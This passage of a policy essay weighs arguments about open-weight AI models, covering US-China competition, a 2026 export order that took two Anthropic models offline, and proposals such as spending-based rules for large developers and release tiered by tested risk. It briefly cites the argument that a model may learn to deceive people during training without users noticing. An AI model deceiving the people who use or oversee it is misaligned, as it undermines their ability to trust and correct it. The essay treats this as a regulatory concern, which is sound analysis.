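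So the draft does not end open release, and with automatic licences it might change little. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS nevertheless saw it as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights. The draft would give officials a procedure they could use to refuse a particular model. McBride assumes that China will supply open models whatever the West does. That assumption now needs the condition that Beijing continues to think it worthwhile.

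That condition matters most for the strongest models. Lambert says Chinese laboratories released their models openly because they needed adoption, attention and feedback. A laboratory that catches up has less need to do this, and a government that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks has more reason to prevent it. If the American and Chinese governments both held back only their most capable models, neither would be giving up the market to the other. They set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026 but have not announced such an arrangement, which would require each to trust the other to comply.

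### Would limits hand over the market?

The best part of McBride's argument is that American law can stop American companies from publishing weights but not Chinese ones. In the year to March 2026, American models accounted for about a third of the growth in tracked downloads, and a ban on publishing weights would put most of that at risk. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's larger open model and one of NVIDIA's had about 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models in their size class.

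But restrictions did not cause the American decline. The short-lived January 2025 rule never covered open models, and Chinese models took the lead that July anyway. Webster observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, and Meta released few new models in the period when Qwen overtook it. McBride could answer that talk of regulation had deterred companies from releasing open models, but commercial reasons explain their choice at least as well. By 2025 the American government officially favoured open models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the American and Chinese AI action plans both call for developing them.

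The clearest test of an American restriction involved closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. They were offline for 18 days, until the department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government never published the order.

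McBride and Ball predicted something like this in 2024, when they wrote that a policy of keeping American AI out of Chinese hands would soon have to block it from the rest of the world, and eventually from everyone. The R Street Institute argues that the shutdown gave Chinese open-weight developers a boost and revealed an American "kill switch". The kill switch is easy to believe, because a foreign hospital or ministry that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight and would not have lost a model on its own servers. The boost is harder to measure. Lambert and Brand's data end in March. In mid-July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but Chinese models had dominated open-model use there long before June.

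The episode supports McBride's concern about trust more than his argument about open models. He had said on the podcast that some Eastern European governments, which the January 2025 rule had put in a second tier, were already talking about turning to open models, and that China's were the best. The episode is also weak evidence against safety legislation, because a secret national-security order gives companies much less warning than a statute with published criteria.

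### Ball's second thoughts

By 2026 McBride's co-author, Ball, was making a different argument. In a post on X on 17 July, reproduced in full by another user (onusoz, 2026), he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He argued that if a free model is nearly as good as the best paid one, frontier companies can't charge as much, so they have less profit to reinvest and investors have less reason to fund the next model. He thought a world dominated by open weights might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. He also guessed that the Trump administration would issue vague official warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models, and that it did not need to ban open source to do so.

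This is only a partial reversal. The 2024 essay was about which country should supply open models, while the post is about how they affect investment. Ball also wrote that he might accept open weights at K3's level of risk. But the essay's claim that openness encourages innovation conflicts with the post's claim that it deprives the laboratories advancing the frontier of investment.

Lambert accepts that open models will slow investment at the frontier, but he expects them to speed up the spread of AI through the economy, and he welcomes the extra time to deal with new capabilities. Stout, who is more critical of Ball, argues that free models pose little threat if customers will still pay for the best one, and that if they won't, that is ordinary competition. This is too simple, because some customers will leave and others will stay, and a partial loss of revenue can still shrink the next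 training run. Nobody in this exchange gives a figure for how much it would shrink.

Financial interests don't settle the question either, because both sides have them. Ball works for a company that sells access to closed models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open weights as the basis of American leadership, and NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run open models.

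### Is "race" the right description?

Some critics reject the idea that AI is a race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for policymakers removing safeguards that might slow their own side down because they fear a rival will dominate AI. He thinks the security problem is real but argues for stronger rules. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that competition will not produce good governance of frontier systems, though technically credible institutions might. It also warns Britain against banning Chinese open models, because a ban would most hurt firms that can't afford American prices. One can therefore share McBride's view of open models without seeing AI as a race.

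The charge of pretext fits some uses of the China argument better than it fits McBride's. In his two essays, he objects to limits on open models but doesn't call for scrapping safety rules in general. A related weakness is that he never says which capabilities would make releasing a model a mistake. If "China will do it anyway" is a good enough reason to release Llama 1, it is hard to see which models it wouldn't justify releasing.

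Other supporters of openness have tried to answer this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Lambert, who thinks people have exaggerated current risks, would still want the very best model to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, so that others have time to prepare. That delay is compatible with most of what McBride wants, since an American open model could trail the frontier by a few months and still compete with Qwen.

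### Which rules does the argument reach?

The argument applies fully to a ban on exporting weights, which the ENFORCE Act might have imposed. It applies to a licensing regime like the MONITOR Act's to the extent that the regulator refuses or delays open models. It applies partly to SB 1047, which allowed open release but might have led a cautious company to keep its weights private.

Disclosure duties for closed developers, such as publishing a safety report or telling California about an accident, do not remove open models or cut off foreign customers. Reporting costs money, but a company like OpenAI that spends billions on training will not fall behind Alibaba because of it. Qwen overtook Llama even though Chinese developers work under rules of their own. Webster describes China's regulation of domestic generative AI services as unusually well developed.

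## What does McBride propose instead?

McBride's alternative to restriction is mostly industrial policy. He set out a first version in a July 2023 Just Security essay, *Regulation is Not Enough*. He accepted new global rules as a first step but thought Russia and China were undermining them by building and exporting an authoritarian alternative. He argued that democracies therefore also had to win the contest to build and use the best AI.

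For this they needed a strong domestic industry, which governments would have to help pay for. They also needed to own the undersea cables, data centres and chips that AI depends on. McBride wrote that American companies already owned most of the cables and data centres. Finally, governments had to bring private firms into national strategy, because the owners of this infrastructure can decide which states and companies may train or run AI on it. He took this last idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. In their 2019 account of "weaponized interdependence", a state with power over the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and cut others off.

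### Does limiting access fit with open release?

The same essay called for action to "limit and control access to the world's most advanced AI technologies". Eleven months later, McBride urged Western governments to support the export of open models, which anyone can access.

One way to reconcile the two is to read "technologies" as chips and infrastructure. The 2023 essay never mentions open models, and its examples of control are the American chip restrictions of 2022 and the power of companies that own data centres. McBride still supported chip controls on the DeepSeek podcast in 2025. On this reading, the United States should deny China the means to train leading models while offering the models themselves to the world.

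The other reading is that he changed his mind. Most people would count models as AI technologies, and he made no exception for them. By June 2024 he was also more doubtful about hardware restrictions, writing in Just Security that attempts to hold China back might have "inadvertently produced the opposite result".

The first reading fits more of what he wrote later, though he probably also became much more interested in open models in between. But it leaves a practical problem. Chip controls make it harder for China to train a leading model, but if an American company publishes one, China can run it with far fewer chips than it would need to train its own. So the two policies fit together only while China has models about as good, as McBride and Ball said it did in the Llama case. If the United States got well ahead, it would have to choose between protecting the lead and publishing the weights,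 and McBride doesn't say in his essays which he would prefer.

### The three measures of June 2024

McBride's June 2024 essay ends with three proposals, each only a clause long. Later papers from the Tony Blair Institute add some detail.

First, he wanted governments to revise their procurement rules so they could use open-source tools more widely. An open model may have no seller, which is awkward for a department used to buying a finished product with a support contract. Under revised rules, the department could download the model and pay a separate company to host and adapt it. This would create business for companies that work with open models and make the government less dependent on one supplier. The Tony Blair Institute report on sovereignty that McBride co-wrote in January 2026 suggests suitable contract terms, including open interfaces and the right to move data and models to another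 provider.

A tender open to open-source models is also open to Chinese ones such as Qwen. Since Chinese models now lead in downloads, the cheapest bid may well use one. A government that wanted to strengthen Western developers would also need a rule about where the model came from, which McBride doesn't propose.

He also wanted new funding incentives, which could mean grants, tax credits or free computing time for developers of open models. This may be his most useful proposal, because a company that gives its model away has trouble recovering the cost of training it, and removing legal restrictions wouldn't solve that problem. But the essay doesn't give an amount, which matters a lot because, according to the 2026 sovereignty report, a state-of-the-art language model costs billions of dollars in computing, data and staff. A few million would pay for adapting existing models, but not for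 building anything close to a rival to Kimi K3.

The Tony Blair Institute's February 2026 paper on open source advises "middle powers", countries with strong technology sectors that can't compete at the frontier, against training national models from scratch, because such models soon fall behind. The institute would rather they paid for people who can adapt models, for shared tools and for the upkeep of open software. It gives the example of Log4j, a small open-source logging library with a flaw that put governments and banks around the world at risk in 2021. A month later, *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), also from the institute, proposed turning the British government's in-house AI team into a national Open-Source AI Lab, which would adapt open models for areas such as health. This is sensible advice for Britain, but it does little for McBride's original aim of keeping Western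 companies in the lead, because the models Britain would adapt often come from Chinese laboratories at the moment.

The last proposal was international agreements to cooperate on open-source AI. Governments could share training costs, data and standards, which would help countries that can't afford much alone and avoid duplicate spending. McBride named no partners or terms. The sovereignty report cites SEA-LION, a project to build models for Southeast Asian languages, as an example of regional cooperation. It also suggests that groups of countries bargain jointly with frontier companies for lower prices and guaranteed capacity.

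### From open models to state capacity

By 2025, American policy had moved towards McBride's position. In August he discussed open models with Nathan Lambert on the *Scaling Laws* podcast. Rozenshtein and colleagues described the episode as covering a swift pivot to open source, after early concern that its security risks outweighed the benefits. With less need to argue that open models should be legal, McBride turned to whether governments could use AI well.

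In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (November 2025), McBride argued that people who compare countries' chips, energy and talent tend to overlook the civil service. A country needs competent officials to double its electricity supply, for instance, or to manage an economy that AI has disrupted. He thought the United States led in frontier AI but had no clear vision of how its bureaucracy should use AI. China already had an effective digital government and was exporting the technology behind it. India had built open-source public systems that many developing countries were adopting.

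The European Union lacks leading AI companies, but McBride wrote that "it is precisely Europe's regulatory approach" that has put it in a position to shape AI-enabled government. He cited the EU's cross-border digital identity and data-exchange systems as evidence.

McBride's support for a common digital identity standard is consistent with his opposition to restrictions on open models, because the standard lets people use a national ID in another country, while the restrictions stop companies from publishing their models. The essay is less convincing when it groups such standards with European rules meant to rein in foreign technology companies, because it gives no evidence that those rules helped anyone build an identity system.

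McBride ended with three possible futures. In one, the United States and the European Union build digital government systems together and export them. In another, both fall short and China supplies most of the world's digital governments. In the third, the United States keeps its frontier models closed and largely to itself, while Europe and India, "possibly alongside China", offer open-source systems to everyone else. He expected these systems to lag behind American ones but still to improve many governments quickly. In 2024 he had treated Chinese success in open models mainly as a threat, but here he included China as a possible partner.

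The January 2026 sovereignty report applies similar thinking to countries that can't build everything themselves. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, and concludes that full self-sufficiency is impossible for most states. It recommends that governments decide, for each layer of the technology from energy to applications, whether to control it, steer it through regulation and purchasing, or depend on others on negotiated terms.

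The report recommends rules for particular sectors and uses rather than a single law covering all AI. These rules would set clear limits on high-risk uses in fields such as health and finance, and allow more room to experiment where the risk is low. The report also warns that too little oversight "leaves systems vulnerable to misuse".

The report recommends long-term contracts with frontier companies, including clauses against interruption. Five months after the report came out, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Such a clause would have been of little use, because a contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the American government. The report's advice to keep some computing capacity at home, and to consider open-weight models for sensitive work, would have helped more.

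McBride wrote the report with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander, and Tony Blair wrote the foreword, so some recommendations may not be McBride's personal views. The preference for sector rules matches what he said alone in 2023 about strengthening existing regulators. He also stressed alliances in the Tony Blair Institute's press release for the report, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), where he said that no country could manage alone and spoke of "striking agreements and forging new tech-alliances". The plan for a British lab is best treated as the institute's position.

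### What about misuse and loss of control?

McBride's programme is least developed on how to reduce the dangers of AI. In his 2023 essay, he lists bioweapons and cyber threats among the "well-known" risks of AI but proposes nothing specific against them. The three measures he proposed in June 2024 would make open models more common, but none of them would make a dangerous model less harmful.

The sector rules in the sovereignty report work best on organisations like hospitals and banks, which have a licence or a reputation to lose. A criminal who downloads a model to attack a hospital will ignore a requirement to assess the risks. Such rules also do little about the 2026 break-ins, which happened during developers' own tests. Leicht adds in *Locked Down* that, without intervention, open models will eventually pose the risks now found at the frontier too.

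thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, puts the dilemma sharply. A bill can't let anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government learns about it, and also deal with catastrophic risks. That's right if dealing with a risk means preventing dangerous models from spreading. But governments can also reduce the damage, and here McBride's interest in state capacity is more useful than he makes it sound. A competent government can get hospitals and utilities to follow the good security practice that Britain's cyber agency recommended against AI-assisted attacks.

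Biological threats are harder to defend against, because people can't be patched like software, but some defences don't involve regulating models. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends closer oversight of laboratory equipment and of the materials needed to make a pathogen. Still, officials can prepare much better if they know what a new model can do, and for closed models they depend heavily on the developer to tell them.

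### Rules for large developers

McBride's former co-author has suggested one way to get that information. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier rules apply to companies rather than particular models. Their example rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

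Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugs. Regulators can approve drugs one product at a time because a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. They supervise the whole bank, however, since a failure inside it can suddenly make a safe product risky. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, an AI company can also cause serious harm by guarding a secret badly or hiring a saboteur, even if each of its models passes every test.

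A spending trigger also avoids some problems with compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. Under a compute threshold, lawyers would also have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed run. Spending has its own grey areas, and a company might split its budget between subsidiaries. The two authors reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that such tricks would be easy to spot with so few firms involved.

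Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties for covered companies, from regular disclosure of new capabilities and safety tests to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants. They support meaningful transparency requirements but take no position on the rest. California's SB 53 is already partly company-based, since its heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute.

Their paper also challenges the sector rules that McBride co-recommended six months later. They argue that a model may learn to deceive people during training, and that the business using it is unlikely to notice. Rules on how AI is used can also apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. The sovereignty report would concentrate on high-risk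 uses, which should avoid cases like this, but someone would still have to decide which uses are high-risk.

The weak point is models behind the frontier. As the cost of a given capability falls, a company spending far less than $1 billion could publish a model that helps people make a weapon, and the rules wouldn't apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for dangerous systems behind the frontier "we do not have any very good answer".

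### Release by tested risk

*Beyond the Binary* starts from the model and asks how safe it is to publish. Before release, the developer would test it against specific threats, such as help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, using thresholds that government safety institutes had helped to write. The result would determine who gets access:

- Most models would remain free for anyone to download.
- If a model crossed a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as they now apply for access to sensitive medical data.
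- Other researchers might use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them run experiments without getting the weights.
- If the developer couldn't release a model safely in any of these ways, it wouldn't release it.

The tests would have to include attempts to remove the model's safeguards. Vetting is also fragile. Meta originally offered Llama 1, the model in the Chinese military case, only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week.

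Supporters of open models have other objections. The R Street Institute argues that tiered access makes American models harder to get and so helps Chinese competitors. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises companies for citing uncertain risks to justify a permanent gap between open and closed models. That criticism applies less to a system based on test results, since developers could release a frontier model openly as soon as it passed. It would apply again if officials set the thresholds so cautiously that no frontier model ever passed.

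### Which of McBride's objections would these proposals meet?

| McBride's objection | Rules for large developers | Release by tested risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy leaves AI with a few trusted companies | Yes, because smaller developers have no duties | Partly, because most models stay open but the riskiest don't |
| Fears of extreme risk lack evidence | Partly, because disclosure would produce evidence | Mostly, because limits depend on test results |
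| Talk of regulation discourages innovation | Mostly, because a company knows its own budget | No, because a developer learns the result only after paying for training |
| Limits on open models help China | Yes, if the duties stop at disclosure | Not for models that fail the test |

Cost is a smaller problem for the developer rules than it may seem. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that would be about 0.5% of the budget of a company just over the $1 billion line. For tiered release, the third row may matter more than the cost of testing, because a company planning to give a model away has to decide whether to spend the money before anyone can say whether publication will be legal.

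A legislature could combine the two, using spending to decide which companies must test their models and the test results to decide what they may publish. Chinese developers would remain outside the system, but regulators could account for this by testing how much a model would add to what is already available. Llama 1 would have passed easily in November 2024, while a model that gave attackers a large new capability would not. McBride could accept such a test without giving up much of his case for open models, but he has not proposed one.
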